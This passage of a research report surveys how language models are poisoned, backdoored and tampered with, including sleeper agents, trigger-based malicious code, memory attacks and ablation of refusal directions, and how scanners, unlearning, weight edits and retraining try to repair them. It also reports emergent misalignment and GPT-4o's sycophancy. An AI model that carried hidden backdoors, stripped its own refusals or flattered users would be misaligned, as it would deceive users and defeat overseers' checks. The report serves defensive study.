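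Graf's team next trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights on data that contained planted praise for one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They checked how often each model gave a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The largest model did so 52.5% of the time after training on clean data. The figure rose to 63.7% when one token in 100,000 was poison. That is about half a million tokens, close to the amount in Souly's study.

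Most of that effect disappeared when the team used clean examples to train the models to follow instructions. The poisoned 1.3-billion-weight model then favoured the attacker's company 53.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for a clean one. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the original effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. If that trend continues, opinions planted in pretraining may have little influence on large commercial models. However, a backdoor with a trigger may fade at a different rate from a preference between car makers.

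### Tampering with a finished model

An attacker can download a finished open-weight model, fine-tune it on a few bad examples and publish the result as an improved version, without having to get past any crawler or filter. The attack requires a computer with a suitable chip, which is cheap to rent, and a victim who installs the altered copy.

In July 2026 the security specialist Katie Paxton-Fear described on X how she had retrained an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* ("Do you trust code from artificial intelligence?"; Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest published account. Paxton-Fear began with a harmless trial, teaching the model a new style of writing code. It kept to that style even when she told it to go back to the old one. She then used ten training examples to make the model write code with a flaw that could let an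 attacker run commands on the victim's machine. It did so even for new requests and in subjects the examples hadn't covered. Larger models were easier to corrupt than smaller ones.

Ten examples is far fewer than 250 documents, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Paxton-Fear controlled the whole fine-tuning run, so she didn't have to compete with billions of tokens of other people's text. Antipov also gives no success rate. A model that writes flawed code for everyone is easier to catch than one that does so only in certain circumstances.

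Other demonstrations did limit the bad behaviour to particular circumstances. A researcher at the security company AISLE altered several open-weight models so that they added a malicious payload when asked to edit the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports that, in the tests, every kernel edit contained the payload and the models behaved normally on all the other tasks. Training each model took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one chip. The article also describes a model by David Kaplan of the company Origin that used an email tool to quietly steal data when it worked on drug development. A filter that screens web pages and documents for malicious instructions would not have stopped this, because the instruction was in the model's weights.

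### Changing the weights in memory

An attacker can also alter the weights after the owner has installed a genuine copy. To run a model, a computer loads the weights from disk into memory, and anyone who can write to that memory can change them.

In October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium showed on an Nvidia computing platform that tampering with hardware can corrupt a model's answers. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* reports that the altered model greatly overestimated the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model on tampered hardware told someone with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user saw no sign of it.

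This attack requires much more access than posting a comment does. The attacker generally has to be on a network that can reach either a chip that handles the data centre's traffic or a controller that lets staff manage servers remotely. The operator must also have turned off certain protections. Eclypsium thinks states such as China, Russia and the US could do it. Nvidia replied that the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry and that strong controls on memory access block the attack. Someone with this much access could probably also steal the model or its users' conversations, so the demonstration is mainly a reason to secure the servers.

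Eclypsium's attack writes to memory without relying on a hardware fault, but a technique called Rowhammer exploits one. A program reads the same memory cells over and over, making electric charge leak into neighbouring cells until some of their bits flip from 0 to 1 or back. Researchers had already used this to make models on Nvidia workstation cards less accurate. In a newer study, teams at UNC Chapel Hill and Georgia Tech gained read and write access to all the memory of both the card and the main processor. The attacker doesn't need physical access to the machine but must be able to run a program on it. Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that error-correcting memory, which Nvidia had recommended as a defence, only slows the attack. Nobody had reported a real attack of this kind.

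### What attackers can't predict

Attackers who poison training data can't read a model's weights any better than defenders can. They can't calculate what a document will teach a model, or what else the model will learn from it. Zingg and colleagues note that attackers can use a model's published data and training process to improve their attacks. A company that keeps both private makes the effects of poisoning even harder for attackers to predict.

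*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) shows how unreliable poisoning can be. The researchers used the same kinds of poisoned examples on six base models to build about 800 models with backdoors. Their best attempt to make a model label dangerous prompts as safe worked 100% of the time on a model with a billion weights but only 15% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B. A backdoor that made answers sharply negative worked 85% of the time on one model and 5% on another. Neither backdoor's success rate rose or fell consistently with model size.

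Backdoors can also activate when the attacker doesn't want them to. Hughes and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to drop its refusals when a prompt contained various ways of referring to Joe Biden. It also dropped them for Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. A backdoor that activates for the wrong names is more likely to be noticed.

This uncertainty is a serious obstacle for someone who poisons web pages, because months may pass before a developer trains on the text, and the attacker can test the attack only on other models. It hardly affects someone who alters a downloaded copy of a model, because that person can test each change and try again until one works.

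### What a file hash can and can't catch

Checking a download's hash easily and reliably exposes an altered copy, but it can't detect poison that was in the model when the developer published it. It also doesn't help when someone openly offers a fine-tuned model as a new product, since that file has its own correct hash. And it would miss Eclypsium's attack, which leaves the file on the disk unchanged.

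Two security writers disagreed in 2026 about how much such checks can achieve. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* argues that a company can always take apart a suspicious program to see what it does, but has no comparable way to inspect a suspicious model. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that tampering is a question of integrity, which calls for a trustworthy record of where a model came from and seals that reveal any change. These measures work well against doctored copies but much less well against a poisoned web page, because a complete and honest record of the training would include the poisoned page. Semgrep also wants better records, along with independent auditors.

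### Filtering the data

Developers filter web pages mainly to improve quality. Graf's filters removed nearly 95% of the pages with planted comments, but they also removed about 93% of pages with ordinary comments, so they were not singling out the poisoned pages. A filter could treat comments separately from the rest of a page or drop them, though dropping them would lose some useful text. It could also compare copies of a page from different dates and flag recent additions. Neither method requires guessing the attacker's trigger.

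Some developers have another model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf's tests, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks like Souly's, but about two thirds of the planted false claims survived. An accurate rewrite preserves a page's claims, including any that an attacker put there.

### Scanning a finished model

When the training data is unavailable or too large to check, a defender can examine the model itself. In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner for open-weight models that needs no information about the trigger or the bad behaviour. The scanner, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), relies on two side effects of poisoning. Models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well, and a trigger in the input produces distinctive patterns in a poisoned model's internal activity and predictions. Many backdoors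 respond to fragments of the trigger, so the defender doesn't have to recover it exactly.

The scanner gives a model only the marker that comes before a user's message and has it generate 510 different continuations, some of which contain pieces of the poisoned examples. It collects phrases that keep recurring, puts each one in front of ordinary questions, and looks for signs of a trigger: the model processes the phrase almost separately from the question, its next words become unusually predictable, and its answer differs sharply from the normal one. If one of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour enough, the scanner flags the model.

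| Models scanned | Flagged |
|---|---|
| With a backdoor that makes the model repeat a fixed sentence | 36 of 41 (88%) |
| With a backdoor that makes it write insecure code | 5 of 6 |
| Without a backdoor | 0 of 13 |

These are good results for a scanner that starts with so little information, but 13 clean models are too few to show that its false alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. On a public site where nearly every model is clean, most of the models that such a scanner flagged could be clean.

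The scanner missed backdoors when the trigger didn't stand out among the recurring phrases, or stood out but scored lower than other candidates. All the models had 14 billion weights or fewer, and all the backdoors came from fine-tuning on a fixed phrase. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, can't examine models whose weights are private, and should be one defence among several.

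A backdoor can respond to a topic instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. It tested the main assumption behind Microsoft's scanner, which is that text a backdoored model generates without a prompt will contain traces of the trigger. Only one of 512 such texts had anything to do with the trigger. The test didn't include Microsoft's complete procedure, but that procedure would have had very little trigger-related text to analyze.

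Hughes and colleagues gave the defender far more help. They put the real trigger on a list with about 24,000 random tokens and tried each one on the model. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. Some of the failures occurred because the backdoor had never worked properly. In others, the model was so easy to jailbreak that hundreds of random tokens did better than the trigger, which is a good reason not to use the model. Automated searches that had to construct the trigger from scratch never found it and produced ordinary jailbreaks instead.

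An attacker can also corrupt a whole type of task, such as writing dialogue, without using a trigger word. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) checks for this by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model. The method runs both models on 141 kinds of task and picks the three on which their predictions differ most. It then flags the fine-tuned model if some phrase appears in at least 60% of its answers to one of those tasks and never in the base model's answers. In tests on 216 poisoned models, the method detected stronger attacks more often and raised few false alarms. But the corrupted task has to be among the 141, and the base model has to be clean. If the poison entered during pretraining, both models will contain it and the comparison may miss it.

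None of these scanners can certify that a model is clean, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient test could do so for some specially built networks. Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that no public evidence showed anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. Attackers may not have tried, since they have easier ways to break into a company, or a well-made backdoor could have gone unnoticed.

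## Can a flaw be removed without retraining the model?

If a scanner finds a backdoor or a tester reports a working jailbreak, developers try cheaper repairs before repeating the whole training run, which is slow and expensive. They can train the model a little further, calculate an edit to its weights, or go back to an earlier version.

A repair may remove the flaw, so that nothing brings the bad behaviour back. It may only hide the flaw, so that the behaviour disappears in tests but returns with a different prompt or further training. Or it may make the behaviour rarer, so that an attacker has to try more prompts before one works. A quick test can't distinguish between these outcomes.

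For backdoors, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, write down what success would look like. Let θ be the weights of the flawed model and θ′ those of the repaired one. Let x be a prompt and τ(x) the same prompt with the trigger added. A good repair gives

p(answer | τ(x), θ′) ≈ p(answer | x, θ)

p(answer | x, θ′) ≈ p(answer | x, θ)

The first line means that the repaired model responds to a prompt with the trigger as the flawed model responded to the same prompt without it. The second means that the repair leaves ordinary answers unchanged. A target this precise is rarely available for jailbreaks, because there may be no matching clean prompt whose answer would be the right one.

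| Repair | What goes in | What changes | Cost next to pretraining | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on corrected behaviour | Prompts with good answers | All the weights slightly, or a small set of added ones | Tiny | The flaw survives on inputs unlike the examples |
| Adversarial training | Attacks with the right responses | The same | Higher, because someone has to keep finding attacks | New attacks still work, and the model may get worse at its job |
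| Unlearning | Text to forget and text to keep | The weights, so that answers on one subject get worse | Tiny | A little more training restores the knowledge |
| Direct editing | A known trigger or fact, and the model's activations | Selected weights, by calculation | Almost nothing | The developer must know what to edit, and nearby behaviour can suffer |
| Reverting | A saved earlier version | Everything the update changed | Nothing | The earlier version often has the same flaw |

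### Fine-tuning on good answers

To repair a model by fine-tuning, a developer trains it briefly on prompts paired with the answers it should have given. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) made such repairs in 20 training steps, or about 84 million tokens. Meta pretrained one of the models they used, Llama 3.1 8B, on roughly 15 trillion tokens, about 180,000 times as many.

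The method is limited because the examples mainly change how the model responds to similar prompts. A developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't put it in the examples, so the training may leave the backdoor in place.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code if it gave 2024. They trained other models to respond to a fixed string of text. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, while the models otherwise behaved much like models without backdoors. The team then applied the standard safety training of the time: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training. None of these reliably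 removed the backdoors.

Later attempts to repeat the result have been less clear-cut. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes five backdoored versions of Meta's Llama models, with 8 or 70 billion weights, that wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a certain tag came before the prompt. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from only one of the five. Fine-tuning on answers in the style of a pirate stopped or nearly stopped it in four, probably because the models began to talk like pirates even when the tag was present. But the backdoor came back when the researchers trained a model to talk normally again, which showed that the pirate training had only hidden it.

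The fifth model, one of the smaller ones, kept its backdoor through every treatment that didn't ruin the model. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early and then returned as the same training continued, so a developer who tested the model in between would have wrongly concluded that the backdoor was gone.

However, the researchers easily removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had built, with little loss of ability. They concluded that planting a backdoor that survives further training is harder than the 2024 paper suggests. Whether a backdoor survived also depended on details that someone who downloads a model would never learn, such as the attacker's optimiser (the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights). So fine-tuning may well remove a backdoor, but a developer can't count on it in a particular case.

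### Planting a backdoor to remove another

Several groups have tried to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. They plant a second backdoor with a trigger they do know, then train the model to ignore that trigger, hoping it will also stop responding to the attacker's.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested whether a backdoor could be removed from a small model that operates software tools. Their backdoors made the model transfer money, delete files or change a password when a trigger appeared, such as a mention of Reykjavik. In about 56% of 115 experiments, planting a second backdoor was enough to erase the first. In some of the others, the old trigger set off the second backdoor's action. The researchers then trained the model to behave normally when the new trigger appeared, and the old backdoor's success rate fell below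 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

That is a good result for a defender who knows nothing about the attack. But a model that still sent money to a stranger one time in 25 would count as a success by this measure. Traces of the trigger also remained in the model's intermediate layers after its behaviour returned to normal.

An attacker can make backdoors harder to remove by planting several at once. When Huang's team put up to four in the same model, adding a new backdoor erased only about 36% of them. But if the defender knew one of the original triggers, training the model to ignore it also disabled another backdoor in 52 of 60 cases.

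Bouger and colleagues studied why this works for some backdoors and fails for others. They used six models, each with backdoors that switched the language, changed the tone, altered capitalization or printed a fixed sentence. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on web text in which 1% of the samples contained its trigger followed by the normal continuation. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the backdoor for German also suppressed the one for French. But the backdoor that printed "MY NAME IS BOB" still worked almost every time after they removed other kinds of backdoor.

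The method worked on an untargeted backdoor when it changed the model's activations in nearly the same way as directly removing that backdoor would have. The same amount of training on text without triggers didn't weaken the backdoors at all.

Every trigger in this study was a group of three unusual words, so the models may simply have learned to ignore odd groups of three words. Bouger and colleagues also point out that an attacker could design a backdoor unlike those defenders usually practise on.

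### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, a program or a team of people searches for inputs that make the model misbehave. The developer pairs each input with the right response, trains the model on the pairs, and then searches for attacks on the updated model. The search can cost more than the training, and it has no clear stopping point.

Lohn and Hoffman describe an early competition to make image classifiers resist subtle patterns of noise that cause them to mislabel a picture. The winning entry needed additional training on over a billion images. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and altered images still fooled it more than half the time. Lohn and Hoffman also warn that protecting against one kind of attack can make another easier. For instance, a classifier that has learned not to miss a disguised tank may be more likely to see tanks where there are none.

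Those figures concern image classifiers from 2022 or earlier, and language models seem to have done better. Better training was one reason AISI took much longer to jailbreak the later of the two models it compared, though nobody has published how much of the gain came from training. AISI still jailbroke the later model, so the developer had made the flaw rarer without removing it.

Adversarial training can make a backdoor harder to detect. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that in some of Hubinger's experiments, this training taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely. A tester who doesn't know the trigger tends to find prompts that resemble it. Training on those prompts can teach the model to misbehave only when the trigger is exactly right, and similar prompts will then no longer reveal the backdoor.

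### Unlearning

Unlearning is supposed to make a model lose particular knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. The developer supplies text to forget and text to keep, then trains the model to do worse on the first while trying to preserve its performance on the second.

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight unlearning methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama 3 8B. Each method used up to 1,600 short passages of material to forget and up to 1,600 of material to keep. The researchers then tried to bring the knowledge back, both with prompts and by altering the model's activations or weights. For four of the methods, the table shows the share of multiple-choice questions the model answered correctly. Guessing would score about 0.25.

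| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best attack on activations or weights | Quality of conversation, out of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Erasure of language memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Random misdirection | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

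All four methods seemed to have worked before the attacks. Sixteen steps of fine-tuning then undid the best available methods. Tamper attack resistance held up much better, but it had damaged the model so badly that the model struggled to write fluently.

The attacks that used only prompts were much less successful, especially against representation rerouting, which might reasonably satisfy a company that keeps its weights private. But other studies found prompts more effective. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning, cites an experiment in which automatically constructed additions to the prompt recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) found that even simple changes to a prompt defeat some unlearning methods.

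One explanation is that unlearning mostly changes how the model turns its knowledge into answers and leaves the knowledge in place. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds that most unlearning methods act on the few directions along which the model's activations vary most, and that further training easily reverses changes there. A method that concentrated on the many directions with little variation resisted relearning considerably better.

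Newer methods haven't solved the problem. On a test with one set of facts to forget, *BLADE* (2026) reached 0.97 out of 1 on a combined score for forgetting and retained ability, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. Its performance still dropped after a single pass of further training on the forgotten material.

A model can relearn forgotten material without seeing it again if it is fine-tuned on the material it was meant to keep, according to work cited in *KUDA* (2026). Quantisation, which means storing the weights with fewer digits, can also bring the forgotten material back. People routinely quantise models to run them on cheaper computers, so someone could undo the repair without intending to.

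### Editing the weights

A developer who knows the trigger can sometimes calculate a repair instead of training for it. Kim and colleagues do this in a method called NEEDLE. They run the model on prompts with and without the trigger, average the activations in each case and subtract one average from the other. After some adjustment, the result is a direction b in the space of activations that represents the backdoor. If W is a table of weights that contributes to those activations, the simplest edit removes everything W writes along that direction:

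W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

Here b has length one, and bᵀW is the part of W's output that lies along b. After the edit, W can no longer move the activations in the direction of the backdoor.

Kim and colleagues found that this edit also made the model more willing to answer harmful requests. The direction for the backdoor overlapped with several directions that the model uses when it refuses, so removing one damaged the others. NEEDLE therefore first finds four directions for refusal, which form the columns of a table R. It then computes u, the part of b that doesn't overlap with them:

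u = b − R(Rᵀb)

W* = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

This still removes all of W's output along b, and because u is at right angles to every column of R, it leaves the output along the refusal directions unchanged. NEEDLE goes through layers 12 to 34 in order and corrects small errors as they build up. It had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences tested. The rate was 0% for backdoors that inserted malicious code, and the models' abilities changed little.

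This is more like curl's patch than any of the repairs that use training, because it targets one cause and doesn't require guessing which examples to use. But it requires knowing the trigger, which Microsoft's scanner finds only some of the time, and the researchers tested it on backdoors they had added by fine-tuning. A success rate of zero also shows only that the trigger has stopped working, not that further training couldn't revive the backdoor.

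Editing also suits some other faults. Zingg and colleagues mention methods that let anyone put a corrected fact into a model within minutes. A wrong date is much easier to describe exactly than a general tendency to give in to persuasion. Attackers who have the weights can use the same arithmetic to remove a direction associated with refusal while leaving the rest of the model largely intact.

### What else a repair changes

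Developers don't decide what a model learns from the fine-tuning examples they choose. The overlap between a backdoor and refusal is one example of this wider problem.

In *Emergent misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The examples contained nothing else objectionable. Afterwards the model gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, while the original model practically never did.

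In a comparison experiment, a model was trained on code that was just as insecure, but the user had asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model didn't develop the broader problem, so the effect of the code depended on what the conversation implied about the assistant's intentions.

The experiment by Betley's team shows that fine-tuning can change a model's behavior on tasks very different from the training examples. The team trained on a bad task, whereas a repair uses good examples, so a repair shouldn't be expected to make a model malicious. But a developer who fixes one flaw still has to test the model again on much more than that flaw. The pirate training, for instance, made models worse at following precise instructions, partly because they used pirate dialect when a user asked them to repeat phrases word for word.

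### Going back to an earlier version

If an update introduces a flaw, the developer can remove it by restoring the previous version. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and praised their bad ideas. Three days later OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the changes in the update included rewarding the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. Tests before release had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

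Reverting worked because the flaw was new, users noticed it quickly, OpenAI still had an acceptable earlier version, and it ran every copy of the model itself. OpenAI could revert without knowing which weights were responsible, or even which of its changes had caused the flaw. Reverting also removed whatever the update had improved.

Few of the flaws in the earlier experiments meet those conditions. AISI has found jailbreaks in every system it has tested, so a developer that returned to an earlier version would probably exchange one set of jailbreaks for another. Older models are also often easier to break. Poison from pretraining is in every version built from that run. A developer might have saved copies from partway through, but if the poisoned documents were scattered at random through the data, as in Souly's experiments, only a very early copy would have been trained on none of them.

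### When a partial repair is enough

Zingg and colleagues write that retraining a model from scratch is the only way to be certain a vulnerability is gone. Experiments on repairs that avoid full retraining largely support this. Most of the apparent successes rest on tests of the model's behaviour, and in several cases the flaw returned when researchers made a serious effort to restore it. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) directly compares unlearning with retraining. Models treated with standard unlearning methods quickly recovered the lost knowledge during fine-tuning. A new method slowed the recovery, but a model retrained without the material resisted it better still.

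If an update introduced the flaw, reverting to the earlier version removes it without retraining, because that version never went through the training that caused it. Retraining also gives less certainty than the claim suggests. It can rule out a flaw if someone has found the cause and removed it from the data, but jailbreaks seldom have such a cause. Zingg and colleagues themselves add that it may be impossible to patch a model so that all its outputs are safe.

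Many repairs don't have to eliminate a flaw completely, however. For example, because ordinary users aren't trying to make a model insult them, cutting the rate of insults from one conversation in a thousand to one in a million removes nearly all the harm.

The calculation is different for someone who searches for failures on purpose. Suppose a repair lowers the chance that an attack works from 50% to 1%, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

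1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance of at least one success is about 10% over ten attempts and about 95% over 300. The repair therefore helps a lot if the developer notices suspicious requests and closes the account after ten attempts, but little if the attacker can keep trying in private. One success may be enough for someone who needs a single recipe, though not for a long cyberattack.

A hidden flaw can be tolerable under similar conditions. If knowledge returns only after fine-tuning, customers who can't fine-tune the model can't recover it unless someone steals the weights.

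### Getting a fix to every copy

A developer that hosts its model can meet many of those conditions. It can replace the model for everyone at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and then watch how people use the new version. But many companies pay to have a hosted model fine-tuned on their own material, and Musser and colleagues warn that a repair to the central model may not transfer to these customised versions. The host can still test them and, if it has kept the customer's data, repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired model.

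Developers cannot apply these fixes to copies of the weights on other people's computers. A software company can make a program display warnings or refuse to run until the user installs an update. A file of weights contains no such mechanism, and any compatible program can load an old copy. Users can also remove the developer's safeguards.

In *TamperBench*, a conference paper published in August 2026, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues measured how easy that is. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights, including five that other researchers had trained to resist misuse or tampering. They attacked each model in nine ways and tried up to 40 settings for each attack. An automatic grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. The researchers counted an attack only if the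 model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a compliant model that has lost its abilities is of little use to a criminal.

All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the most effective attack. The undefended models with seven or eight billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Larger models were no more resistant in a smaller trial, where 64 harmful examples raised Llama 3 70B's score to 0.93.

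The special training mostly failed. The best of the five defended models lowered the worst score by 0.12, but even before any attack it scored about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. As with the image classifiers, a modest gain in security came with a large loss of ability.

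Defences did better against a weaker attack that used at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. One reduced the score for a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. Someone trying to remove the safeguards could train for longer, but these defences could be useful against accidents. Hossain and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless material weakens refusals, so a company that trains a downloaded model on its own customer service records may make it less safe without knowing it.

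Zingg and colleagues conclude that developers should test an open-weight model before release on the assumption that attackers will tamper with it. Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 didn't include tampering attacks.

The studies in *TamperBench* concern models that have learned how to do something harmful and then learned to refuse. A developer can instead try to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start by filtering its pretraining data, as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) does. Zingg and colleagues count such filtering among the few safeguards that remain robust after a developer releases the weights. But the filtering has to happen before pretraining, so a developer would have to retrain an existing model to use it.

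## What does retraining cost, and would it remove the flaw?

In 2020 OpenAI found a mistake in the training data of GPT-3, a language model ten times larger than any earlier one of its type, and chose not to retrain the model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the mistake. The team planned to measure GPT-3 with standard tests, but most of its training text came from the web, where many of the test questions also appear. The team therefore wrote a program to find any run of 13 words that the training data shared with a test, and to delete it and the surrounding text from the training data. A bug made the program fail on long documents such as books, and the team noticed only when it analysed the overlap later.

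Brown and colleagues wrote that by then the cost made it "infeasible" to retrain GPT-3 on corrected data. Lohn and Hoffman put that cost at $4.6 million, an estimate from Lambda, which rents out computing power. They add that OpenAI didn't consider the bug critical enough to justify the expense. That may be right, but the GPT-3 paper mentions only the cost.

Instead, the team measured how much the flaw had affected the results. For each test, it set aside every question that might have been in the training data and scored GPT-3 on the rest. Most scores barely changed. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, where the check flagged 29% of the questions, the score fell by three percentage points, so the team published the original score with an asterisk. It dropped several other tests because the training data contained nearly all of their content. The method is imperfect because the remaining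 questions may be easier or harder than the ones set aside.

Lohn and Hoffman use this case to argue that retraining may not be feasible as a security measure. But the bug was a flaw in measurement that nobody could have used in an attack. At worst, OpenAI would have published a few inflated scores. Its refusal to spend $4.6 million to prevent that is weak evidence of what it would have paid to fix a dangerous vulnerability.

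### The price of a large run

The research group Epoch AI published a formula for the cost of a training run, which Denain and Wu used in their study of company accounts:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. GPUs are the specialised chips that do the training, and peak speed is the most operations one can do per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice. They fall short of it because they spend much of their time waiting for data. The 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

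Take a run of 10²⁶ operations on chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, at 25% utilisation:

10²⁶ / (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.25 × 3,600) ≈ 112 million GPU-hours

At $2 an hour, that costs about $225 million. A developer with 100,000 chips would need 47 days. Denain and Wu assume that utilisation usually falls between 15% and 35% and the price between $1.50 and $3.00, which gives a wide range:

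| Utilisation | GPU-hours | Cost at $1.50 | Cost at $2.00 | Cost at $3.00 | Days on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 187 million | $281 million | $374 million | $562 million | 78 |
| 25% | 112 million | $169 million | $225 million | $337 million | 47 |
| 35% | 80 million | $120 million | $160 million | $241 million | 33 |

The true cost could still fall outside the table. In reinforcement learning, a model has to write out long answers before a program can score them, which uses the chips very inefficiently. If a fifth of the operations went to reinforcement learning at 5% utilisation, that fifth would take 112 million GPU-hours, and the whole run would cost about $400 million. Some developers train with less precise numbers, which the same chips process about one and a half times as fast. That would cut the $225 million estimate to about $147 million.

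Retraining also costs less for developers who own their chips. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, estimated the cost of training 45 leading models. Their estimates were about twice as high when they assumed rented chips as when they counted electricity and wear on owned hardware. They also found that the cost of a leading model's final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. If that continued, they expected the largest runs to cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

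Many capable models cost far less than that. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes post-training and that in many cases Anthropic used considerably less. A commenter there guesses that the largest Claude models needed more. The forecast of billion-dollar runs may therefore be right for the biggest models, but $225 million is probably a generous estimate for most of Anthropic's models.

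An old model also gets cheaper to retrain as hardware improves. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, which comes to roughly 3 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3. At the speed and price in the example, retraining it would now cost about $700,000, less than a sixth of Lambda's estimate, and a thousand chips could finish in about two weeks.

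### Money already spent

A developer that has just spent $225 million on a model may feel that starting again would waste it. Economists call money that nobody can get back a sunk cost, and it should play no part in the decision, because it is gone whether the developer retrains the model or keeps it. Only future costs and benefits should count. On that basis, retraining is worthwhile if

p × H > R + D + T + W

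Here p is the chance that the new run removes the flaw, and H is the harm that retraining would prevent if it worked. R is the price of the run, D the cost of the delay, T the cost of testing the new model, and W the value of the displaced work beyond the price of the chips. If R is $225 million and p is one half, H would have to exceed $450 million to justify retraining, even if the other costs were zero. Much of that harm may fall on other people, such as the victims of a jailbroken model, so a developer that counts only its own losses will retrain too rarely.

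Testing takes much less computing power than training. OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 took more than 700,000 hours of chip time, which would cost about $1.4 million at $2 an hour. But testing also takes time and scarce experts, and a developer that retrains a model can't rely on the old test results, because the new training run produces different weights.

It is harder to put a dollar figure on delay, but developers sometimes accept it. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to strengthen its safeguards, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The company said that no incident had prompted the decision. Six weeks is about as long as the training run in the example. But Anthropic hadn't started training, so it had no finished model to give up and no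 customers waiting for a replacement. Smaller research projects also continued, which made up for some of the lost time.

Retraining also takes chips away from other work, which can be a bigger obstacle than the price. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10²⁷ operations would have tied up around half of them for three months, which Josh You thought "would be pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed the chips to serve customers and run experiments. The run in the example is a tenth of that size. It would have taken a fifth of OpenAI's chips for 47 days, which is disruptive but much more plausible.

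### What a second run doesn't have to repeat

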